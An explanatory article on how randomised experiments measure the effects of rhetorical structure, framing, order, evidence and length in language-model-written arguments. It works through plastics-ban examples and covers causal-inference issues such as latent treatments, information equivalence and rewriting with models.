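# How experiments measure the effect of rhetorical structure, framing and order in arguments written by language models

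## What a persuasion experiment compares

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message changes what people think. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group a different text or no text, ask everyone the same question and compare the answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write thousands of versions of the same argument and argue with each participant individually. This lets researchers vary an argument's reasoning, the aspect of the issue it emphasizes and the order of its points, and test whether each choice changes people's answers.

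Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, adopts O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a deliberate and successful attempt to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some freedom. This excludes coercion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguishes persuaders, who offer reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive them. Asking people whether they agree can't separate the two, because an invented statistic and a true one could both raise agreement by five points. Researchers therefore have to check the claims separately.

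### One argument in four versions

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thousands of short arguments for a government ban on single-use plastics. Each argument came from three steps. At each step, their software picked one of ten subtopics, such as harm to marine life, the failure of recycling or the success of existing bans, and one of ten structures. Each structure had a set opening, such as "For example" for an illustration, "However" for a concession or "Evidence shows that" for an appeal to authority.

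| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Starting text | Plastic waste kills sea animals. Recycling catches too little plastic. Bans work: for example, shops in California already manage under one. |
| Different structure | Plastic waste kills sea animals. Recycling catches too little plastic. Bans put shops to some trouble; however, shops in California already manage under one. |
| Different topical frame | Towns pay to clear plastic waste. Recycling catches too little plastic to cut the bill. Bans work: for example, shops in California already manage under one. |
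| Different order | Bans work: for example, shops in California already manage under one. Recycling catches too little plastic. Plastic waste kills sea animals. |

Rhetorical structure means the kind of reasoning or appeal a text uses and how its parts relate. The version with the concession keeps the point about California but uses it to answer an objection instead of as an illustration. Topical framing means which aspect of an issue a text stresses, here dead animals or town budgets. An order effect is a difference in belief change caused only by presenting the same points in a different order. Even these small edits change some of the content too. The concession adds a cost that the starting text never mentions, and the version about town budgets drops a claim about animals as well as the emphasis on them.

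What could such a change do to a reader? A belief, in the everyday sense, is something a person holds true, for instance that recycling catches too little plastic. An attitude is an evaluation, for or against something, such as the ban itself. Druckman sets out a common model that ties beliefs to attitudes. A person judges a policy on several attributes. Write *v* for the judgement on one attribute and *w* for the weight the person gives it, with all the weights adding up to 1:

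Attitude = *v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + …

Suppose a reader scores the ban +4 for its effect on nature and −2 for its effect on shopping, and weights them equally. The reader's attitude is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. A text that dwells on nature might shift the weights to 0.8 for nature and 0.2 for shopping, which raises the attitude to 2.8 even though both scores stay the same. A text about Californian shops might instead raise the shopping score from −2 to 0 and leave the weights unchanged, for an attitude of 2.

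In Druckman's account, framing changes how much weight a person gives each attribute, or which attributes the person considers. In one of his examples, people who think of a hate group's rally as a matter of public safety have a reason to forbid it, while people who think of it as a matter of free speech have a reason to allow it. A survey question about the policy measures a person's overall attitude but not the attributes and weights behind it. From here on, "belief change" means an argument's effect on a person's stated agreement with a claim or policy, estimated against a control group, regardless of how the argument produces that effect.

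### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

Each participant has one answer they would give after reading an argument and another they would give without reading it, but a researcher can observe only one of them. The researcher therefore can't measure the argument's effect on a single person, but can estimate its average effect on a group by randomly assigning what each participant reads. Random assignment makes the groups similar, up to chance, in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, including those no one thought to measure. A difference between their average answers then reflects the text. If participants chose their own reading, the difference could also reflect their existing views, since people who pick an essay against plastics probably dislike plastics already.

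Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, write the average treatment effect of an assignment as

τ = E[*Y*(*z*) − *Y*(*z′*)]

The average effect of condition *z* relative to a comparison condition *z′* is E[*Y*(*z*) − *Y*(*z′*)], where *Y*(*z*) is the answer a participant would give under *z*, *Y*(*z′*) is the answer the same participant would give under *z′*, and E is the average over participants. In a randomised experiment, this equals the difference between the two group averages if four assumptions hold. Each condition must be a well-defined treatment. One participant's answer must not depend on what another participant received, which can fail if two flatmates take the survey together and discuss it. Assignment to conditions must be independent of how participants would respond. Finally, every condition must have some chance of being assigned.

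The comparison condition is often a control group, which receives no persuasion on the issue. It lets researchers account for changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because a question about plastics made people think about plastics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) mostly measured effects against people who had no persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used an active control group, whose members chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political subject, so that the experience of chatting could not by itself explain the difference between groups.

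Suppose 1,200 people take part in a study of the plastics ban, 400 in each of three groups, and afterwards rate their agreement with the ban from 0 to 100. The control group averages 55, readers of the version with the example average 61, and readers of the version with the concession average 63. Subtracting the control group's average gives estimated effects of 6 points for the version with the example and 8 points for the version with the concession.

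A different set of participants would have produced slightly different averages, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval with each estimate. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 400 participants, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(25²/400 + 25²/400), or about 1.77 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 3.5 points, on either side of the estimate.

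| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example against control | 6 | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| Concession against control | 8 | 4.5 to 11.5 |
| Concession against example | 2 | −1.5 to 5.5 |

Both texts clearly have an effect, but the results don't show which has the larger one, because the interval for the difference between them includes zero. For a difference of 2 points, the interval would exclude zero only with about 1,200 readers per text, three times as many. Studies of structure, framing and order usually focus on the difference between two persuasive texts, so they need much larger samples than a test of whether a text persuades at all.

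Asking readers the question before the text as well as after it, and adjusting for their earlier answers, can reduce the number of readers an experiment needs. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments. If earlier and later answers in the invented study correlated at 0.8, this adjustment would reduce the leftover scatter from 25 points to 15, and fewer than 450 readers per text would be enough.

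Some of the persuaders in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were ordinary people from an online survey panel. They raised agreement by an average of 4.7 points over the control, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1. This does not mean that 4.7% of people changed sides, because the same average could result from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

### A single message and a conversation

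A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same request can produce different wordings. The prompt is the text someone gives the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user.

In many experiments, researchers randomise these instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. For one strategy, they told the model simply to be as persuasive as possible. For others, they told it to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing.

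With a single message, the researcher can read the text beforehand and give everyone in a group exactly the same words. This isn't possible in a conversation, because the participant writes half of it. Fresh and Shin describe the model's side as a policy, a rule that turns the conversation so far into the next message; the system prompt is one component of it. Because the policy responds to what the participant writes, someone assigned to an uncivil chatbot can still have a civil conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist steers the conversation back to courtesy, while the troll opens with an insult and the conversation becomes more hostile.

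Random assignment still gives the effect of deploying the rude chatbot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rudeness. How rude the chatbot was depended partly on the participants' characters, which may also affect their answers afterwards. The plastics case would have the same problem, because a chatbot instructed to stress sea life will probably end up discussing prices with someone who keeps asking about them.

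Conversation seems to persuade more than a single message. In two of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by a model while others talked with the same model. The conversation moved agreement 2.94 points (41%) further than the message did for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52%) further for its GPT-4.5. The persuasive conversations in these studies lasted nine minutes on average, so the difference may come from the extra time and text as well as from the model's ability to respond.

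### What generated text changes

Language models remove an old limit on these experiments because they can generate far more arguments than a research team could sensibly write by hand. Ten subtopics and ten structures give 100 options per step, so three steps give a million possible sequences. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments per topic from these sequences. Unlike a leaflet, a model can also answer each participant's own objections.

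Even when a language model writes the arguments, testing 5,000 of them on 400 people each would take two million participants. Researchers can instead pool many texts that share a feature, or ask another model to pick the better of two arguments, as Bamberger and colleagues did. But a preference between two texts doesn't show that either one changed anyone's belief, and Bamberger and colleagues call for experiments that measure people's beliefs before and after reading. They say these experiments could vary rhetorical structure, topical framing and ordering.

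Generating the texts with a language model doesn't solve the problem in the toy table either. Any one message combines several features that might matter, as Fresh and Shin point out, so randomising texts shows which text worked but not which of its features made it work.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that such models were more persuasive than even expert humans in text conversations. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, language models cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

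Anyone who knows which choices in an argument change beliefs could have software search for the best combination and then produce arguments that use it in bulk. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that their method lends itself to this, and that a real or simulated audience could supply the feedback. It is less certain how much such a search would achieve in ordinary life. Simon regards getting people's attention as the harder part, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that result from a field experiment with 3,160 participants.

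Defenders need the same knowledge, because a developer who wants a model to avoid emotionally abusive patterns of argument first has to find out which patterns those are. Bamberger and colleagues propose this use for their method. Persuasive text can also protect people. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written "prebunking", which prepares people for false claims before they meet them, on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election. They presented it as either a fixed article or a chatbot conversation. Choosing between those formats, or between two wordings of the same warning, requires the same comparison that a campaign makes when it tests its advertisements.

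## Making texts that differ in one feature only

To test whether a story persuades better than a statistic, a researcher needs two texts that differ in that respect and in nothing else. Such pairs are hard to write. This invented paragraph argues from statistics:

> The council should ban plastic bags. Volunteers found 4,200 bags on the town's beaches last year, and 38% of the dead seabirds they collected had plastic in their stomachs. After the next town banned bags, its count fell by 60% in two years.

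If the researcher tells a language model to make the same case with a story, the result might be this:

> Maria has walked the town's beach every morning for thirty years. Last spring she found a young gull choking on a plastic bag, and she held it while it died. No bird should suffer like that for the sake of our shopping. The council should ban plastic bags before it happens again.

The new version adds a story, but it is also nine words longer. It drops the evidence that a ban worked next door, adds a moral judgement and some urgency, replaces a group of volunteers with one named resident, and moves the recommendation from the first sentence to the last. If its readers end up more supportive of the ban, any of these changes could be the reason.

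If a paragraph that tells a story also differs from the comparison paragraph in other ways, randomly assigning readers to the two paragraphs doesn't isolate the effect of the story. The experiment measures the combined effect of all the differences between the texts.

### Latent treatments

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) call a feature like "tells a story" a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing a text that has it. Each such text is an implementation of the feature. They reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, all from two leading political science journals. The researchers were interested in the particular messages in only one article, and in a feature of the messages in the other 50.

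In their notation, participant *i* reads a text *X*ᵢ. A codebook function *g* records whether the text has the feature, so that *Z*ᵢ = *g*(*X*ᵢ) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A second function, *h*, covers everything else in the text that affects people's answers, and *B*ᵢ = *h*(*X*ᵢ). The researcher chooses *g* but doesn't know *h*. The participant's answer depends on both, and the average effect of the feature is

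ATE = Σ_b (E[*Y*ᵢ(1, *b*)] − E[*Y*ᵢ(0, *b*)]) × Pr(*B*ᵢ = *b*)

For each combination *b* of other features, this method compares texts that have the feature being studied with texts that lack it. It then averages the comparisons, weighting each by how common its combination is.

What researchers usually calculate is simpler: the average answer among people whose text had the feature, minus the average among everyone else. Fong and Grimmer prove that the two quantities agree if the usual conditions for a randomised experiment hold and the texts meet two more:

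1. The measured and unmeasured features together account for people's average response to a text, and every combination of unmeasured features occurs both with and without the measured one.
2. The unmeasured features either are statistically independent of the measured one or have no effect on the answer.

Randomly assigning texts doesn't guarantee the second condition, which Fong and Grimmer compare to the assumption in observational research that no important variable is missing.

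They illustrate the danger with made-up campaign adverts, some attacking an opponent and some discussing policy. In the example, a researcher wants to measure how attacks affect turnout but hasn't recorded which adverts discuss policy.

| Advert | Share of all adverts | Turnout among people who see it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no policy | 20% | 40% |
| No attack, policy | 40% | 50% |
| Attack, no policy | 30% | 35% |
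| Attack, policy | 10% | 39% |

An attack lowers turnout by 5 points in adverts that don't discuss policy and by 11 points in those that do. Half of all adverts discuss policy, so the true average effect is −8 points. But discussing policy raises turnout, and only a quarter of the attack adverts do so, compared with two-thirds of the others. Simply comparing turnout between people who saw attack adverts (36%) and people who saw other adverts (46.7%) therefore gives an effect of −10.7 points. This overstates the true effect by a third, even though each person saw a randomly chosen advert. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

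The researcher can fix this by going back to the adverts and coding them for policy. Every possible confounder of this kind is in the text, so anyone who thinks of it can measure it, which isn't true of most things social scientists study. With only one text per condition, however, measuring doesn't help, because every difference between the two texts coincides perfectly with the feature. Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing. One experiment in their review compared an ethnic appeal to vote with a message about recycling. Only the appeal told people to vote and named the month of the election, so no analysis could separate the effect of those reminders from the effect of the ethnic content. Two-thirds of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed were open to aliasing, and 97% used a single text per condition.

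Using several texts per feature also helps because a feature's effect may depend on the rest of the text. A story may work well in a short, plain leaflet and badly in a technical one. Even a perfect pair shows the story's effect in only one setting, and to generalise from it the researcher has to assume that the effect would be the same in others.

### What readers infer from a changed phrase

Two texts that differ in only one phrase can still lead readers to different beliefs about the facts. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) used a well-known study of whether Americans would support an attack on a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Some participants read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), reports that the word "democracy" also made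 people more likely to think the country was wealthy, European, mostly Christian and white, and allied with the United States. Any of those beliefs could make someone less willing to attack it. Pomeroy and colleagues, in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that the assumption about race explains much of the reluctance to attack democracies.

Two versions are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything other than the feature under study. Dafoe and colleagues predict when this condition will fail using a simple model, in which readers know roughly which things tend to occur together in the real world and update their beliefs sensibly. On that model, changing a phrase will shift beliefs about anything that usually accompanies it. For example, readers who see a precise figure for dead seabirds could infer that officials have investigated, while those who read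 about Maria's gull could infer that nobody has counted.

Readers' inferences can spoil an experiment, depending on the question it is meant to answer. A campaign choosing between two leaflets wants to know the effect of the whole presentation, including the inferences readers draw from it. A psychologist who claims that narrative form itself persuades has to rule out those inferences as the cause.

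To detect the problem, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask readers about background facts that the change should not have affected. They also tried three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract had no effect. Stating the background details in both versions balanced readers' beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Writing a chance event into the scenario, such as a lottery that decides which employees get subsidised childcare, tended to balance all the background beliefs, though a contrived lottery can be hard to believe or can weaken the manipulation. A lottery rarely fits into an argument about a real policy, so stating the same facts in both versions is usually the practical choice.

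### Hand-written pairs and templates

The traditional method is to write one text, change the feature by hand and leave every other word unchanged. Even a careful writer can hold fixed only what they notice, and the method usually yields only one pair of texts.

Changing only one feature also forces a choice between control and realism, which is easiest to see in research on speech. In *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style*, Damann, Knox and Lucas (2024) used audio software to change the pitch or volume of campaign recordings while keeping the words the same. This isolated one quality of the voice, but people don't naturally raise their pitch without changing anything else. They also hired voice actors, who sounded natural but changed several qualities at once. Similarly, two versions of a text by a good speechwriter would read naturally but differ in more ways than two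 versions that differ in exactly one word.

Factorial templates use interchangeable parts to make many texts instead of a single pair. Fong and Grimmer built short texts in favour of helping the 2019 Hong Kong protesters from seven kinds of statement, including statements about the protesters' bravery, China's threat to American security and the United States' commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. They were studying the commitment, so they wrote 100 versions of it, varying the verb tense, the way of giving the date, and whether the law protected "freedom", "autonomy" or something similar. The parts could combine into 555,660 different texts. Fong and Grimmer also varied how many other statements appeared with the commitment, so that including it didn't necessarily mean leaving out another statement.

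In each of two rounds, about 2,000 people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should help. Mentioning the commitment raised agreement by 5.2 points in December 2019 (standard error 1.7) and by 2.7 points in October 2020 (standard error 1.2). These figures are average marginal component effects, meaning the effect of one part of a text averaged over the other parts that appear with it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) treats this as the natural quantity to estimate when a text carries several latent treatments.

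Texts with the commitment mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s more often than the others did, and old dates might themselves make a promise seem more serious or outdated. Because the design included texts with and without dates, Fong and Grimmer could code every text for dates and adjust for them without running another experiment. The estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

Templates fail when their parts don't fit together. A sentence that begins "However" needs something to contradict, and randomly joined statements can read like a list. Bamberger and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their arguments about plastics by fixing only the opening words of each step and letting a model write the rest, but this gives up some of the control that a template provides.

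### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can produce hundreds of pairs of texts in an afternoon, but it may change more than the one feature it was told to change. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that because a model has learned which words and ideas occur together in real texts, an instruction about one concept can bring in related concepts. For example, a model asked for a biography of a politician with military service might well also make the politician older and more conservative.

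Rewriting an existing text holds more fixed than writing from scratch, since the source supplies the topic and most of the facts. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), models rewrote scientific papers in both directions on each of six rhetorical dimensions, including claims of novelty and the presentation of evidence. Every rewrite of a paper started from the same anonymised baseline, so changes didn't accumulate. Each model produced twelve versions of each paper, for a total of 2,880 manuscripts. The scores came from AI reviewers, so they don't measure effects on human beliefs, but the same design would work in an experiment with people.

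Its two-way structure matters because rewriting leaves marks of its own. Models fix typos, smooth the grammar and tidy the formatting whether or not anyone wants them to. Compare an original with its rewrite, and all that polish counts as part of the feature's effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. Write Re(*y*, 0) for a rewrite of text *y* without the feature and Re(*y*, 1) for a rewrite with it, and let *R* be the score a text receives. For a text that starts with the feature, the estimate is

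*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

The model first removes the feature from the text, then puts it back in a second rewrite. Researchers compare these two rewrites and leave out the original, so both texts have the model's polish.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with a reward model, a program that scores text as a stand-in for human preferences. They measured the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should be zero, and added typos to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. A language model's first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, estimates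 from single rewrites became more biased as the number of typos increased, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Double rewriting rests on two assumptions. The model's unintended changes must be the same in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without altering it. Typo correction satisfies the first assumption. Turning statistics into a story probably doesn't, because the model will tend to add names and feeling, and to remove them when it turns the story back into statistics. Double rewriting would then cancel out the polish, but the texts would still differ in feeling. The first rewrite can also lose facts. If it replaces "38% of the dead seabirds" with Maria's gull, the second rewrite has no figure to restore and may invent one, so the researcher should supply the facts with each instruction.

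A feature's effect also depends on the starting text. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of adding a feature to texts that lack it can differ substantially from the effect of removing it from texts that have it. Removing a statistic from a paragraph written around it may weaken that paragraph more than adding a statistic would strengthen another one.

### Using the model's internal representation

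Researchers can also accept texts that differ in more than one feature and correct for the unwanted differences afterwards. A language model converts each text it processes into long lists of numbers that encode the text's meaning and style. To make the correction, Imai and Nakamura use 4,096 of these numbers per text from Llama 3, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. In principle, the numbers encode all the features that nobody thought to measure.

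A researcher can't adjust for all of these numbers, because they also encode whether the text has the feature. Texts with the same numbers would either all have the feature or all lack it, so there would be nothing to compare. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a neural network to compress the numbers into a shorter summary, a "deconfounder", that keeps the information that helps predict people's answers beyond the feature itself. They then estimate how likely a text with a given summary is to have the feature, and combine these probabilities with the predicted answers to estimate the feature's effect.

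They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people read congressional candidates' biographies and rated the candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They had Llama 3 repeat each biography word for word to obtain its internal numbers for texts that people had written. They estimated that military service raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods, which must learn their own representation from the texts, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 on the same data. The second is hardly credible on a 100-point scale, and the spread shows how much the estimate can depend on the method of adjustment.

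The crucial assumption is separability, which means that someone must be able to change the feature without changing the other influential features. When Imai and Nakamura simulated a feature that overlapped heavily with its confounders, every method performed badly, including theirs. If the summary predicts the presence of the feature almost perfectly, the feature may not be separable. Military service is easy enough to separate from other features, but "tells a story" and "arouses emotion" may not be.

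In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity while it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder, which splits that activity into many separate features that people can often interpret, and turn one feature up or down. They concede that this is rarely "surgical", because related features change too. So they also measure how strongly each finished text expresses the feature, remove that information from the numerical description of the text, and adjust for what is left. In simulations, this recovered known effects much better than adjusting for the full description, but the method has not yet been shown to work for effects on what people believe after reading.

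### Repairing the pair

To repair the two paragraphs about plastic bags, the researcher first has to define the feature more narrowly, for example as whether a paragraph reports a count of many cases or describes one case. Everything else should then match, including the recommendation at the start and the evidence from the next town.

> The council should ban plastic bags. Volunteers who clean the town's beaches examined 50 dead gulls last year and found plastic bags in the stomachs of 19. In the next town, which banned bags two years ago, volunteers now find far fewer of them on the sand.

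> The council should ban plastic bags. A volunteer who cleans the town's beaches opened up a dead gull last year and found a plastic bag in its stomach. In the next town, which banned bags two years ago, volunteers now find far fewer of them on the sand.

The versions are now 47 and 48 words long and have the same structure, source and moral tone. They still differ in information, because readers can learn how common the problem is from 19 gulls out of 50 but not from a single gull. Rewording can't remove this difference, since the statistic has to report a frequency. To test presentation alone, the researcher could tell both groups beforehand that about two in five dead gulls contain plastic. A placebo question about how many gulls out of 100 swallow plastic would show whether that worked.

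The repair removes Maria and the dying bird, so the second version is hardly a story any more. It also removes the emotion, which a researcher may suspect is what makes stories work. It would be better to vary emotion separately, by adding "The birds had starved slowly" to half of the statistical texts and "The bird had starved slowly" to half of the single-case texts. The researcher can then use the four versions to estimate the effects of the single case, the emotion and the two together. The researcher also needs to repeat the experiment with turtles, blocked drains and other towns, so that the result doesn't depend on one example about gulls.

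### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check tests whether a text has the feature it was meant to have. In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) had models debate 146 controversial topics with instructions to use or avoid one of four strategies: causal, empirical, emotional or moral argument. A second model read each argument and could send it back for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments, which GPT-4o scored for all four strategies while playing five different members of the public. The correlation between the instruction and the score ranged from 0.79 for emotional arguments to 0.86 for moral ones.

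A model that checks another model's work may use the same definition of "emotional", so Ji and colleagues also recruited 355 college-educated people, trained them and quizzed them on the definitions. The human ratings were also clearly higher for every strategy when the model was told to use it.

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an automatic check that needs no language model when it runs. It scores a text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using word lists and fixed rules, so a researcher can trace any score back to particular words. To validate the index, the team asked annotators who didn't know the scores to pick which of two texts showed a dimension more strongly. The index measures signs of evidence and can't distinguish a real statistic from an invented one.

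Raters should find that the gull paragraphs differ in their use of statistics but not in emotion, moral language, urgency or clarity. The ratings of the last four features are the useful ones, because they can reveal unintended differences. The check covers only the features on the list, which is a reason to keep many versions of each text and allow for adjustment later.

### Length and evidence

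Length is the difference that researchers most often try to remove. One reason is the psychological finding, cited by Gong and colleagues, that people who aren't much involved in an issue may take a greater number of supporting points as a sign of strength. But a text that includes two studies will be longer than the same text without them unless something else changes.

Suppose average agreement is 54 after people read a 50-word argument without studies, and 60 after they read a 90-word version with two studies. If a researcher pads the short version to 90 words with neutral filler, the estimated effect of the evidence depends on how people react to the filler. If it bores them and agreement drops to 52, the evidence seems to add 8 points. If the extra length impresses them and agreement rises to 57, the evidence seems to add only 3. Cutting the longer text to 50 words is no safer, because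 the cuts will fall on the explanation of what the studies mean.

Padding can also distort an automatic check. For many features, *Persuasion Index* computes a score of 1 − e^(−0.5*r*), where *r* is the number of matching words or phrases per 100 tokens (the words and word fragments into which software divides a text). A 100-token text with two matches scores 0.63. Padding it to 200 tokens without adding a match lowers the score to 0.39.

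Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature. Their example is the tone of an attack advert, which they regard as part of what makes it an attack. Such consequences aren't always easy to identify, even for them. In an analysis of Donald Trump's tweets, they did adjust for positive wording. With that adjustment, the estimated penalty among Democrats for tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton fell from 45 to 34 points on a scale from −200 to 200.

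Citing a study as evidence adds words, so someone who wants to know whether to add evidence to a leaflet should let the version with evidence be longer. Someone with a fixed 50-word slot should compare different uses of those 50 words. To test whether length itself matters, a researcher can write short and long versions both with and without evidence, and use several kinds of filler so that the result doesn't depend on one kind.

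## Measuring whether beliefs changed

Researchers must choose what to ask readers of the texts. For the two paragraphs about dead gulls, they could ask how strongly readers support a ban on plastic bags, whether they would vote for one, whether they will donate to a beach clean-up, or which paragraph they find more persuasive. Which paragraph does better can depend on the question.

### Agreement, votes and donations

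The most useful measure is usually a rating of agreement, often from 0 to 100, that participants give before and after reading. Researchers then compare the groups' later answers, adjusting for the earlier ones. They still need a control group, because people rarely give the same answer twice. If someone's answers on a 0–10 scale vary around a fixed opinion with a standard deviation of 1, two answers will differ by about 1.1 points on average.

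*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models. About three-quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. Among people who discussed proposals on US politics, answers before and after the chat differed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, so isolating the effect of the discussion requires a comparison with the control group. Opinions also became more spread out after the policy discussions, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it.

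Asking about agreement only after the argument is simpler and gives participants no earlier answer to remember, but it requires many more people. A yes-or-no question resembles a vote, but it misses most changes in agreement. It would count a move from 49 to 51 as a change of side but would not register a move from 10 to 40. Suppose answers follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25. An argument that adds 1 point on average raises the share of people above 50 by only 1.6 percentage points. Detecting that increase takes about 57% more participants than detecting the 1-point change on the full scale.

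Donations and signatures show whether people act on what they say, though someone can be persuaded and have no money to give. Stated agreement seems to be a fair substitute for behaviour when the aim is to find the better of two messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* analysed 317 studies covering 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Other survey answers are less reliable substitutes. In the charity conversations that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews, changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect their donations.

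### Texts that win on ratings

Asking people to rate an argument's persuasiveness requires relatively few participants, because one person can judge dozens of arguments. *I understand your perspective* (2026) points out that much of the research on persuasion by language models has measured perceived persuasiveness.

In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had both ratings and a measure of actual effects. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about 8 points, so ratings may have some value, but even at 66%, the top of that range, choosing the higher-rated message would be wrong about one time in three.

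An earlier meta-analysis seems to contradict this. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes across 40 results, and concluded that ratings are useful for testing messages. O'Keefe's objection is that such correlations compare people, whereas anyone choosing a leaflet has to compare leaflets. An invented example with six readers shows the difference:

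| Leaflet | Readers' ratings of the leaflet | Readers' agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60, 40 (average 60) | 70, 50, 30 (average 50) |
| B | 75, 55, 35 (average 55) | 75, 55, 35 (average 55) |

Across the six readers, ratings and agreement correlate at 0.95, but leaflet A gets better ratings and leaflet B produces more agreement. O'Keefe calculated the correlation across messages instead of people and found an average of about zero (−0.05) over 35 studies. A likely reason for the correlation across people is that they find arguments for their existing views convincing. A smoker who already plans to quit will probably praise an anti-smoking advert and is also more likely to quit, even if the advert has no effect.

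Experiments with language models have produced similar gaps between ratings and belief change. Participants in *DeliberationBench* found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most of these qualities. But the six models did not differ significantly overall in their effects on beliefs. With only about 43 people per model on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.

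In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had several models explain why answers to common-sense questions were plausible or implausible. Four annotators chose the best and most believable explanations, and GPT-4o got the most votes, so the main study used its arguments. People who read GPT-4o's argument for a correct answer rated that answer as less plausible than people who read no argument. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.26 points for one set of questions and 0.44 for another. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious made it seem doubtful. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

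Ratings of persuasiveness and actual persuasion can also move in opposite directions when an experiment prepares readers differently rather than changing the text. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants first played the part of a language model in training. Their odds of being persuaded by AI agents were 42% lower than the control group's, but they tended to rate the agents as more persuasive (5.21 against 4.85, p = 0.052). Perhaps they had become better at recognising persuasion, and so at resisting it.

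### Turning choices into a ranking

Instead of rating arguments one at a time, people or a model judge (a language model that picks the better argument in place of people) can compare them in pairs. Researchers often convert the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ))

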